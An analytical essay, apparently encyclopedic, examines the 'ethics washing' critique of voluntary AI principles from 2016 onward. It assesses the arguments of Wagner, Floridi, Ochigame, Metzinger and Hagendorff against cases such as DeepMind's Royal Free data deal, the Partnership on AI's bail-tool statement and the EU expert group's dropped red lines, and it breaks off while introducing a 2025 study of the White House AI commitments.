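# The "Ethics Washing" Critique of Voluntary AI Principles

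## The first AI principles and Wagner's objection, 2016–2018

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or institutions to appear responsible without accepting any real constraint. Critics of the technology industry took up the phrase in 2018, when companies, governments and research institutes were publishing dozens of sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The critics complained that these documents placed almost no burden on the organizations that issued them and, worse, helped to hold off binding law. The best-known versions of the charge came from Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, in 2018; Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked at the MIT Media Lab, in 2019; and Thilo Hagendorff, an AI ethicist, in 2020. The hardest part of the charge to prove is the forestalling claim, which holds that voluntary principles made binding regulation later, weaker or less likely.

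Voluntary principles, also called guidelines or codes, are published statements of how people should build or use AI, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In a typical example, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies wrote in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) that developers should prevent or detect discriminatory biases in the data behind AI systems and see them "neutralised at the earliest stage possible". Under self-regulation, an industry also polices the rules it has written, as newspapers do when they fund a press council to rule on complaints. Binding regulation comes from a public authority, and courts or regulators enforce it. If a biased hiring program turns someone down because of their race, that person can sue under discrimination law, whatever principles the employer has published.

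In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google and its sister company DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which also has academic and non-profit members, to work out good practice. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, listed other early efforts: a policy paper from the engineers' association IEEE, the 23 Asilomar AI Principles with hundreds of signatories, and a draft declaration that a forum in Montreal had put online for public comment. Google published its own principles in June 2018. *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) counted more than 70 recommendations on the ethics of AI in two years. Floridi thought the number grew partly because organisations feared seeming left behind if they did not publish a declaration.

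They also had to respond to scandals. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. That spring thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI.

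### Where the words came from

"Ethics washing" plays on "greenwashing", in which a firm pretends to be kinder to the environment than it is. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the phrase widely known in April 2019, but it was already in print. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation. From "ethics-washing" to ethics-shopping?*, credits it in an endnote to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, who gave a talk at a Cambridge conference on 29 May 2018.

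"Ethics shopping" has been used in two senses. Wagner took the phrase from the European Group on Ethics, which had warned in March 2018 that "regulatory patchworks" might lead developers to move their AI work to regions with lower ethical standards. Floridi used it to describe an organisation choosing or adapting, from the many sets of principles on offer, the ones that justify what it already does. An organisation can do this without moving abroad, whereas a company that does move may be escaping a law. Floridi admits that most of the documents differ more in wording than in content, which would leave organisations little to choose between. The reply is that loose wording lets each reader interpret the principles in whatever way suits them.

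Floridi's paper is a catalogue of five such "malpractices", each with a remedy.

| Risk | What the organisation does | Floridi's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Chooses principles to fit its existing conduct | Clear, shared public standards |
| Ethics bluewashing | Makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look more ethical than it is | Transparency, public education and, in time, certification |
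| Ethics lobbying | Exploits ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid good and necessary law, or its enforcement | Good law, real enforcement and public exposure |
| Ethics dumping | Exports research that would be unacceptable at home, then imports the results | Ethical conditions on public research money; certification of products |
| Ethics shirking | Does less ethical work where it wrongly expects less return | A clear allocation of responsibility |

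Ethics lobbying comes closest to the forestalling claim. Floridi considers the objection that it is a poor strategy because legislation eventually catches up, and answers that delay alone can do plenty of damage. Lobbyists may also win a more favourable law, or get around a strict reading of an existing one. But Floridi writes only that private actors "are at least suspected" of ethics lobbying, and gives no example of a company doing it.

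Floridi belonged to the Commission's expert group on AI and had sat on Google's short-lived advisory council. He thought self-regulation was worth protecting from people who abuse it. In his view, it can help where no law exists yet, where a law needs interpreting, or where doing the right thing goes beyond what the law requires. One of his examples is a medical procedure that a hospital could legally automate in full but should not.

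### Wagner's argument

Wagner's five-page chapter, in a book on the profiling of European citizens, argues that nearly all policymakers agree something must be done about technology but hardly any can say what, so they treat "ethics" as if it were a policy. For governments "unable or unwilling" to regulate, ethics is an easy alternative, and it also gives meaning to companies' existing self-regulatory schemes. Wagner writes, "In this world, 'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" He criticizes governments at least as heavily as companies, which the word "washing" tends to obscure.

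Wagner then argues that an ethical framework can ask a company to go beyond its legal duties, but can also give it an opportunity to ignore them if talk about values replaces talk about compliance. Wagner sees this as part of a wider resistance to regulation and supports the point with examples from elsewhere in technology policy. The Internet Governance Forum, a venue for international discussion, has no means of carrying out what its participants agree on. Microsoft's proposal for an international agency to identify who was behind cyberattacks gave states a comparatively minor role, and researchers at the RAND Corporation suggested leaving states out altogether. These examples show resistance to regulation, but none concerns AI principles or shows ethical language displacing a law.

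Wagner's AI example is the European Commission's 2018 announcement that it would draw up ethics guidelines for AI. The Commission planned to base them on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, after a large consultation, and to build on the statement by the European Group on Ethics. Wagner found this baffling because the Charter is already law, and the Commission could have called for its implementation if it wanted AI to respect the Charter.

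According to Wagner, the plan produced a set of "potential fundamental rights". If a shop scans its customers' faces, a customer can use data-protection law to complain to a regulator or go to court, but a customer who relies on a guideline that AI should respect privacy can only point out that the shop has not followed it. The Commission threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them or what they would contain. Wagner concludes that the guidelines would become binding "only if" companies violated them often and publicly enough for the Commission to act. This puts a conscientious company in an absurd position, because following the guidelines helps to postpone the law that would make other companies behave well. Wagner asks whether such a company should break the guidelines in order to make them binding.

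The argument proves less than it seems to. Publishing guidelines did not repeal any rights, so anyone who had a claim under the Charter in 2018 kept it. The Charter also mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It applies only partly to private companies. Guidelines that applied the same values to companies could therefore add something, even if nobody could enforce them. And the paradox holds only if the Commission legislates solely in response to scandal, which Wagner assumes. Wagner's point about presentation is still sound, because a government that describes rights as ethical aspirations may teach people to think of them as optional.

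Wagner is also a little unfair to the European Group on Ethics. The group was worried about uneven national rules and wrote before the Commission announced its plan, but Wagner's chapter says it warned of ethics shopping "in the approach followed by the European Commission". The group wanted its principles to serve as a basis for "global standards and legislative action", which is close to the opposite of escaping regulation. Wagner calls sustainability, one of those principles, completely unrelated to fundamental rights, but Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions sustainable development. Wagner's complaint that the list omits freedom of assembly and cultural rights is fair.

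### The DeepMind case

Wagner's other AI case is an anecdote from a conference panel, where a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved but took no responsibility for a scandal over patient data. DeepMind had received the health records of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the speaker blamed on the British government. Wagner gives no name or date for the panel, so readers have to trust his description.

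On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service, signed an agreement with Google covering about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy, in *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, told the hospital that it had shared the data on an "inappropriate legal basis". Doctors may share records without asking patients when the purpose is their direct care, but Caldicott's view was that the purpose had been to test the app, AuntMinnieEurope reported in *NHS questions use of patient data by Google AI firm*.

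The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the hospital had not adequately informed patients (*Royal Free - Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law*, 2017). It told the hospital to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. The ICO could impose fines of up to £500,000, but accepted a signed undertaking instead.

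Wagner is right about the missing legal basis, but the ICO ruled against the hospital. DeepMind had acted as a "processor", handling data on someone else's instructions, and not as the "controller", which is responsible for the decision to share it. *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that an independent review cleared the company of breaking the law on that ground. The DeepMind employee who pointed at a public body was therefore partly right. But it was an odd argument for an ethicist to make, because answering a question about a company's ethics by saying that the legal fault lay elsewhere gives up the claim that ethics goes further than law.

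Wagner distinguishes "thick" approaches from "thin" ones to separate serious efforts from empty ones. A thick approach, whether framed as ethics or human rights, meets at least six criteria. Wagner says that both DeepMind and the Commission fell short of many of them, but doesn't go through the list. The table does so for the Royal Free project, drawing on the ICO's findings and on *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017). That paper criticized the deal, and DeepMind responded with a formal complaint to the journal that published it, as the journal's editor recounted in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018).

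| Wagner's criterion | The Royal Free project |
|---|---|
| Early and regular engagement with everyone affected | Not met: the ICO found that patients would not have expected this use of their records |
| A mechanism for independent outside oversight | Met late: DeepMind appointed outside reviewers for its health work in 2016, after the agreement was in force |
| Transparent procedures for decisions | Not met: Powles and Hodson found a lack of clarity and openness |
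| A stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them | Unclear: Wagner discusses no such list |
| No substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights | Not met, if one remark at a conference can stand for the company |
| A clear account of how the commitments relate to the law, and of what happens when they conflict | Doubtful: the hospital had to establish a proper legal basis afterwards |

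The project looks weak against the criteria, but the hospital is responsible for some of the worst marks. The criteria also leave much to judgement. Wagner does not say how much oversight is enough or who counts as a relevant stakeholder. The Commission's planned consultation would seem to satisfy the demand for outside participation, yet the Commission is placed in the same category as DeepMind. The requirement that ethics must not replace rights restates the chapter's conclusion as a test. The most useful criteria require things an outsider can look up, such as an oversight body or a statement on conflicts with the law.

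Wagner's abstract calls the chapter a "provocation", and Wagner did not claim to have written a full-scale study. The chapter relies on two AI cases, has no systematic data, and identifies no bill that principles stopped or weakened. It supports the claim that principles forestall regulation with a plausible mechanism and a suspicion. Wagner acknowledges that many advocates of ethical technology think "long and hard" about it, and says that law and ethics can work side by side, especially in product design. Wagner closes with the worry that ethics itself suffers when people treat it as a substitute for regulation.

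### Bietti and "ethics bashing"

Other critics were less careful. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) argued that they had started to equate ethics with company ethics boards, and called this "ethics bashing". According to Bietti, they mistook moral philosophy for a public-relations strategy, set it against political organising, or dismissed it as ivory-tower talk.

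In a longer version, Bietti (2022) names some targets of her criticism. Philip Alston, a human rights expert, had joked at a conference in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Paul Nemitz had asked which AI problems society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable law. Bietti objects to separating ethics from law in this way. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, she holds that people constantly make moral judgements when they write and interpret laws. Condemning a sham ethics board is also a moral judgement, so critics who attack ethics are relying on it themselves.

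Bietti argues that an in-house ethicist does society little good while the company controls the ethicist's mandate and funding, and that moral inquiry loses its worth when the inquirer may not question what the employer wants. She adds that even sincere work can make a contested product look settled and leave the public less able to imagine alternatives. One of her examples is IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, which she attributes to political pressure after the death of George Floyd rather than to the company's internal ethics process. She concludes that many corporate ethics efforts "largely remain a façade".

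Bietti cites Wagner for the phrase "ethics washing" but does not count him among the bashers, which seems right, since he proposes six ways to do ethics properly. Her objection does apply to one sentence, in which Wagner calls ethics "distinct from the law and human rights". A follower of Dworkin would dispute that on philosophical grounds. But Wagner needs only a narrower distinction, between rules that people can enforce in court and rules that they cannot, and this holds on any theory of law. Patients at the Royal Free could turn to a regulator because Parliament had passed a Data Protection Act, and Bietti, who wants "effective laws and robust external checks", does not object to that. The critics' disagreement is therefore closer to the question that Green (2021) put at the centre of the dispute over technology ethics: what ethics entails, and "who gets to define it".

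## Ochigame's and Metzinger's accounts from inside, 2019

Rodrigo Ochigame thought that a few technology companies were already defining “ethical AI”. Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group that Joichi Ito led at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab, and left in August 2019, right after Ito apologised for taking money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame published *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* in The Intercept (2019). Ochigame had internal emails and had attended some of the meetings, whereas Wagner had relied on public documents and a conference panel.

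Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" fitted into a campaign by technology companies to escape binding legal limits on their most controversial products. In 2018 campaigners were demanding such limits on technologies like facial recognition, which Amazon was selling to police departments. The companies answered with principles and with software for detecting bias. Facebook announced a tool called Fairness Flow in May, and IBM announced AI Fairness 360 in September. Google set up an outside ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after a backlash over the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

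The argument rests on a distinction between three things a legislature can do about a technology. It can pass no law and leave companies to their principles, pass moderate rules that encourage or require technical adjustments without cutting much into profits, or restrict the technology, up to an outright ban. Ochigame expects companies to accept either of the first two and fight restrictions. Talk of fairness suits them because it moves the discussion from whether to use a system to how to improve it. Large firms may even prefer moderate rules to none, since they can more easily pay for compliance specialists.

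Ochigame's example is facial recognition. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California, and Somerville in Massachusetts, banned their own agencies from using it. Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for laws that would require tests for bias instead. A system that misidentifies black people more often than white people would fail such a test, but its maker could train it on more faces until the error rates matched. Police could then use it to identify everyone at a demonstration.

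On this account, the forestalling claim is mostly about weaker law, since companies may welcome a mild statute. That makes the claim harder to refute, because lobbying against a law counts as evidence for it, and so does lobbying for a law, unless that law would seriously restrict the company's own products. The pattern also doesn't show that ethics talk made any difference. Microsoft would presumably have preferred bias tests to a ban even if nobody had published any principles, and four cities passed bans while the companies were actively campaigning on ethics.

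### The Partnership on AI and California's bail law

The article's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, of which the Media Lab was a member. In August 2018 California's governor signed S.B. 10, a law to abolish cash bail, the money defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial. Courts would instead make more use of risk-assessment algorithms, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. The law required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address "any implicit bias" in these tools. That November the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

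Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, because the tools are trained on records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which partly reflect where police look for crime. If people in a poor and a rich neighbourhood use drugs equally often but police patrol the poor one more heavily, its residents are arrested more often and get higher scores. Statistical corrections cannot easily account for offences that nobody recorded. One colleague complained that the Partnership's draft seemed to "validate" risk assessment by treating bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lent the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it. The group urged Ito to quit.

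Ito partly agreed. David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, had suggested that search and social media firms set up a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees Wall Street's securities firms. Ito replied that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that don't seem to work well, such as bail scores. In January 2019 Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. Ochigame reports that they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both claimed to have started with nobler intentions. Neither responded to requests for comment. The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

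The emails are good evidence that a senior member thought the Partnership was weakening his group's position, but poor evidence of why it would do so. Ochigame identifies no company that asked for a change to the statement, and points out that none of the big firms in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. Ochigame uses the second point to explain why the staff could make a concession in the final text, which noted that many experts think nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. But it also removes the obvious motive for softening the draft. Perhaps the companies feared a precedent, since all five founders were in the much larger market for facial recognition. Or perhaps the softer text was a compromise among dozens of members who disagreed.

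The final text also seems to have been harsher than Ochigame's description of it. S.B. 10 originally prompted the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which came out in April 2019 and appears to be the finished version of the disputed statement. In it the Partnership described "serious and unresolved problems with accuracy, validity, and bias" in the data and models behind the tools. According to Legal Futures' *AI tools “too biased” for sentencing decisions*, an overwhelming majority of those consulted agreed that current tools "are not ready for decisions to incarcerate human beings". Ochigame quotes the "meek concession" about hearings but leaves out this much stronger conclusion.

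Still, the colleagues who worried about legitimacy had a point. The Partnership's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), presented the report as a list of "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", which implies that a tool meeting them would be fit to deploy, though members disagreed about whether improvements could ever solve the problems. Four days after the report appeared, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had promoted pretrial risk assessment for years, endorsed the report's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) and continued to recommend validated tools.

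S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law. Some civil rights groups had also opposed it, partly because of the algorithms. The case therefore fits the forestalling claim poorly, because this binding law would have spread the technology and the Media Lab researchers were fighting part of it.

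### The money

Ochigame also traces who funded AI ethics research. The MIT-Harvard Ethics and Governance of AI Fund had $27 million. Facebook gave $7.5 million in January 2019 for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and two months later Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation. Current or former technology executives ran many of the new institutes. Ochigame concludes that most well-funded work on ethical AI matched the industry's agenda of adjusting controversial technologies rather than restricting them by law, but does not count how much of the work did so.

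Etulain, Barry and Horváth evaluated the MIT-Harvard fund in 2021 and 2022 for the foundations behind it. They put the total at $26 million: $10 million from Luminate, a foundation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group, $10 million from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. This was mostly technology money, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, but none of the five companies that founded the Partnership was a donor. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which published Ochigame's article, as Ochigame discloses. The article probably would not have appeared there if Omidyar's funding determined what its recipients wrote.

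Some of the fund's grantees worked for the same restrictions that Ochigame says ethics talk serves to prevent. Etulain and colleagues found that about one in four grantees linked specific policy changes to their work, including a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts, a New York City law on oversight of police surveillance, and two court rulings, won by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, against the use of AI to implicate or imprison people. Grantees have an incentive to claim credit for policy changes, and the fund's own backers commissioned the evaluation. Still, these changes are hard to reconcile with a scheme to protect the industry from bans.

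The evaluation gives more support to a different worry, that a small circle of acquaintances can shape a field by choosing which projects to fund, without telling anyone what to conclude. The fund's director, Tim Hwang, had been Google's global public policy lead for AI. Of the roughly $23 million awarded, $14.5 million went to the Media Lab and its partner centre at Harvard. Another $8.1 million went to grantees whom Hwang and the two centres found through their own networks, and only $750,000 went through an open competition.

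The AI Now Institute at New York University is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Ochigame lists it among the bodies with industry ties, because a Microsoft researcher co-founded it and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded it. Yet in December 2019, the month of Ochigame's article, AI Now called on regulators to ban emotion-recognition software from important decisions about people.

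Ochigame concedes that some of the research is "useful and nuanced", and that work on fairness predates the lobbying effort. Microsoft computer scientists, with Cynthia Dwork as lead author, published what was arguably the field's founding paper in 2012. Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that Microsoft managers encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame sees this as corporate capture of an honest researcher's ideas, but wanting to avoid regulatory problems can also mean wanting to obey the law.

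Critics often compare technology companies' grants with the tobacco industry's, which biased research on smoking. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious and to demand disclosure. But the number of professors who have taken company money shows how many could have been influenced, and is only weak evidence of how many were. Finding that out would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question, such as whether police should use facial recognition at all. Even that would miss the subtler effect of funding on which questions get studied. Ochigame's testimony makes this effect plausible but does not show how large it is. DataEthics.eu's *Follow the Money*, a sympathetic response, proposed a headline saying that Big Tech "buys" academia, which goes further than the evidence does.

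### Metzinger and the missing red lines

Metzinger, who teaches at the University of Mainz, sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. That week, he criticized the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also called them the best in the world on the subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted his article in *Expert commentary*.

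The group had 52 members. In slides for a European Parliament event in March, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and complained that only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 industry members, or half the group, by including lobbying associations. Internal documents cited in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* show that the Commission had first planned for more civil society members and fewer companies. A spokesperson explained the shortage of ethicists by saying that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics".

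Metzinger's main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw them up. After several workshops they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Two members gave matching accounts and one named a person, which is more than Ochigame could offer for the bail statement.

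The public draft of December 2018 kept only a weakened version of the list. The AI HLEG, as the group called itself, put the disputed uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and admitted that members had not agreed how worrying they were. It objected to mass scoring of citizens "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights", which condemns scoring only where it already violates people's rights. It warned that autonomous weapons could lead to an arms race, but added that they might reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children.

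Metzinger said that no non-negotiable principles remained in the final version, which slightly overstates the change. The guidelines state that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system "should not proceed in that form" where no acceptable trade-off exists. But they dropped a list of specific prohibited uses. This matters in practice because a developer can usually persuade itself that some acceptable trade-off exists, but has much less room to argue around a rule such as "do not score citizens". Some of the missing prohibitions later became law, in narrower form, in the EU AI Act.

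The fullest reply came from Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the expert group for the Commission. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) pointed out that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but neither Metzinger nor anyone else did. Smuha added that on the most controversial points, the divisions were often not between industry and everyone else.

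The point about divisions holds for long-term risks, which the group argued over until the last hour of its last meeting. Metzinger wanted the guidelines to discuss artificial consciousness and machines that might escape human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if that section stayed. Only a footnote survived. But Smuha's examples are long-term risks and the principle of beneficence, so they do not rebut what Metzinger and Pachl said about red lines. Consensus is also a weak defence on red lines, because the same rule that stops any faction from forcing text in lets a determined faction keep text out.

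Smuha's response to the claim that the guidelines forestall regulation is more convincing. Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or substitute for regulation. The guidelines disclaim any such purpose in strikingly similar words, but a disclaimer proves little. The group's policy recommendations, which the Commission had also requested, are better evidence. In June 2019 the same 52 members called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Hasselbalch, who called the guidelines a success in *A human centric approach to AI*, also thought that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation.

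Ethics work demonstrably delayed legal work once. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the ethics guidelines, and that the pause was still in force the following April. They remarked that this served Digitaleurope and its member companies well. But the cause was the Commission's tight timetable, and the group still delivered its recommendations in June, when they were due.

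Metzinger's complaints changed over time. In 2019 he dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy, and as decoration for an investment strategy. In April 2020, two months after the Commission published a white paper on AI, he and another ethicist from the group protested in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. In July 2021 he told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that the basic European idea was exactly right and that trustworthy technology could give Europe a selling point against the United States and China.

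As a remedy, Metzinger wanted universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry", as Times Higher Education reported in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). But Ochigame had seen the industry's influence inside a university. The two positions are compatible only if someone other than the industry funds the universities' work. Metzinger had proposed setting aside 12.5 percent of the investment in AI for a European ethics hub and a teaching network across the continent's universities.

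## Hagendorff's comparison of guidelines, and whether promises are kept

Thilo Hagendorff had the independence Metzinger wanted for AI ethics, since he worked at the University of Tübingen and the German Research Foundation funded his research. He also read more widely than the earlier critics. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), he compared 22 guidelines and asked whether such documents affect the decisions people make when building AI. His short answer was "No, most often not."

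Hagendorff found the documents by searching Google and five academic databases for six phrases, such as "AI ethics" and "AI principles". He followed the first 25 results, searched their references and checked his list against an inventory kept by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. He excluded documents that were more than five years old or written for a single country. He made exceptions for documents from the European Commission, the Obama administration and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence because he saw the EU, the United States and China as the three AI "superpowers". He then marked which of 22 topics each document discussed in at least one paragraph, or merely mentioned if the document was very short.

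Hagendorff admits that the sample leans towards Western documents and excludes anything not written in English. He also excluded company policies unless press coverage had made them well known, so the comparison does not represent companies in general. Four of the 22 documents are annual reports from the AI Now Institute, and two are successive versions of the same IEEE text, so one organisation's interests can be counted several times. The preprint, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), compared 21 documents, only one of which discussed the hidden costs of AI. In the published version, two documents discuss them, because Hagendorff added another AI Now report.

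Hagendorff doesn't mention having a second reader check his marks, and at least one of his statements about the documents is wrong. He writes that none of them discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in every domain. OpenAI's charter, which is in the sample, is almost entirely about it, and the Asilomar principles include one on superintelligence.

### What the guidelines cover

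Privacy and fairness each appear in 18 of the 22 documents, and accountability in 17. Ten discuss legislation. Only three discuss whistleblower protection, and only two discuss hidden costs, such as poorly paid workers who label training data and the energy and minerals the hardware uses. None discusses industry-funded research, one of Ochigame's main subjects.

Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics are those for which engineers have a technical fix or could develop one. A programmer can add random noise to a database so that nobody can pick out an individual, or adjust a model until its error rates match across groups, but can't raise a labeller's wages this way. On this reading, the guidelines favour problems that the industry can solve without changing its business. Ochigame made a similar point about fairness.

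This explanation fits the counts only loosely, though. The common good has 16 marks and no technical fix, while explainability, which computer scientists have worked on extensively, has only 10. Recent history could also explain the top of the list. Cambridge Analytica was a privacy scandal and COMPAS a discrimination scandal, and both subjects already had a body of law to borrow from.

Hagendorff also offers an explanation based on gender. The psychologist Carol Gilligan contrasted a "calculating" ethics of justice, which she found more often in men, with an ethics of care, and Hagendorff sees the ethics of justice in almost all the guidelines. Women made up 41.7 percent of the named authors, or 31.3 percent without the AI Now reports. But women lead AI Now, and the preprint's table shows that all of AI Now's reports cover fairness and most cover privacy and accountability. Because AI Now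 raises these topics as often as everyone else, their prevalence is poor evidence of a male way of thinking.

Hagendorff's comparison of industry and science needs correcting because he counts the IEEE, an engineers' association, as industry. He reports that industry documents cover 9.1 topics on average and scientific ones 10.8, which makes companies look only slightly less thorough.

| Document counted as industry | Words | Topics |
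|---|---|---|
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition | 108,092 | 18 |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, earlier draft | 40,915 | 14 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | 2,272 | 9 |
| Partnership on AI | 1,481 | 8 |
| IBM | 4,488 | 6 |
| Google | 882 | 6 |
| DeepMind | 417 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 75 | 6 |

The eight documents average 9.1 marks each, for a total of 73. Without the two IEEE texts, the average falls to about 6.8, with 41 marks across six documents, and the gap with science grows from less than two topics to four. Length is part of the reason, but the Asilomar principles touch on 12 topics in 646 words, while IBM's text touches on six in 4,488.

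In Hagendorff's table, Microsoft, Google, IBM and the Partnership on AI have no mark for legislation. This is the table's best evidence for the claim that voluntary codes forestall legislation, since a code that never mentions law might leave readers thinking that none is needed, but it is weak evidence. Microsoft's entry is a list of keywords, and the company was lobbying for a facial recognition statute in Washington state while that list didn't mention law.

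### Whether codes change conduct

Hagendorff claims that guidelines do not change how people in the industry behave, and that they forestall regulation. These causal claims need different evidence. For the second, he cites a 2017 policy primer by the legal scholar Ryan Calo but does not test the claim himself. He says companies can point to their membership of the Partnership on AI when they want to stifle demands for regulation, but gives no example of a company doing so. He acknowledges that Google had recently asked for more concrete laws, but dismisses the request as vague.

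The claim about conduct rests mainly on one experiment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants that the company's culture was built on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and showed them a short version of the code. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios and chose between two actions, or said they were unsure. In one scenario, a developer with work to finish could copy company data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, for students or for professionals.

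Hagendorff cites this experiment as finding that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", but it was too small to establish that. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 27 percentage points among professionals. In a scenario about collecting user data, 28 percent of the students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44 percent of those who did not. Among professionals, the figures were 31 and 39 percent. These gaps may be due to chance or to a real effect that the study could not detect, and McNamara and colleagues warn that a larger sample might have given significant results. In the hard-drive scenario, 32 of the 34 students without the code already chose to stay late, so there was almost no room for improvement.

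The comparison group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment measured only what the text of a code adds to a general statement of good intentions, not the full effect of having a code. Reading a page before a questionnaire is also very different from working under a code for years, with training, a manager who refers to it and colleagues who can quote it when they refuse to do something. Participants reported what they would do, and nobody observed what they did. The ACM code addresses individual professionals, whereas Google's principles were a company's promise about which work it would take on. Hagendorff also leaves out the earlier studies from other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions and two that found no effect.

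One significant result in the experiment came from a scenario resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, while the other students were more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways too, but people may well learn more from a story about what happened to a company than from a list of duties.

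### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect them from theft and label AI-made images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each. A company could earn a point, for instance, by showing that it had let outsiders try to make its model misbehave.

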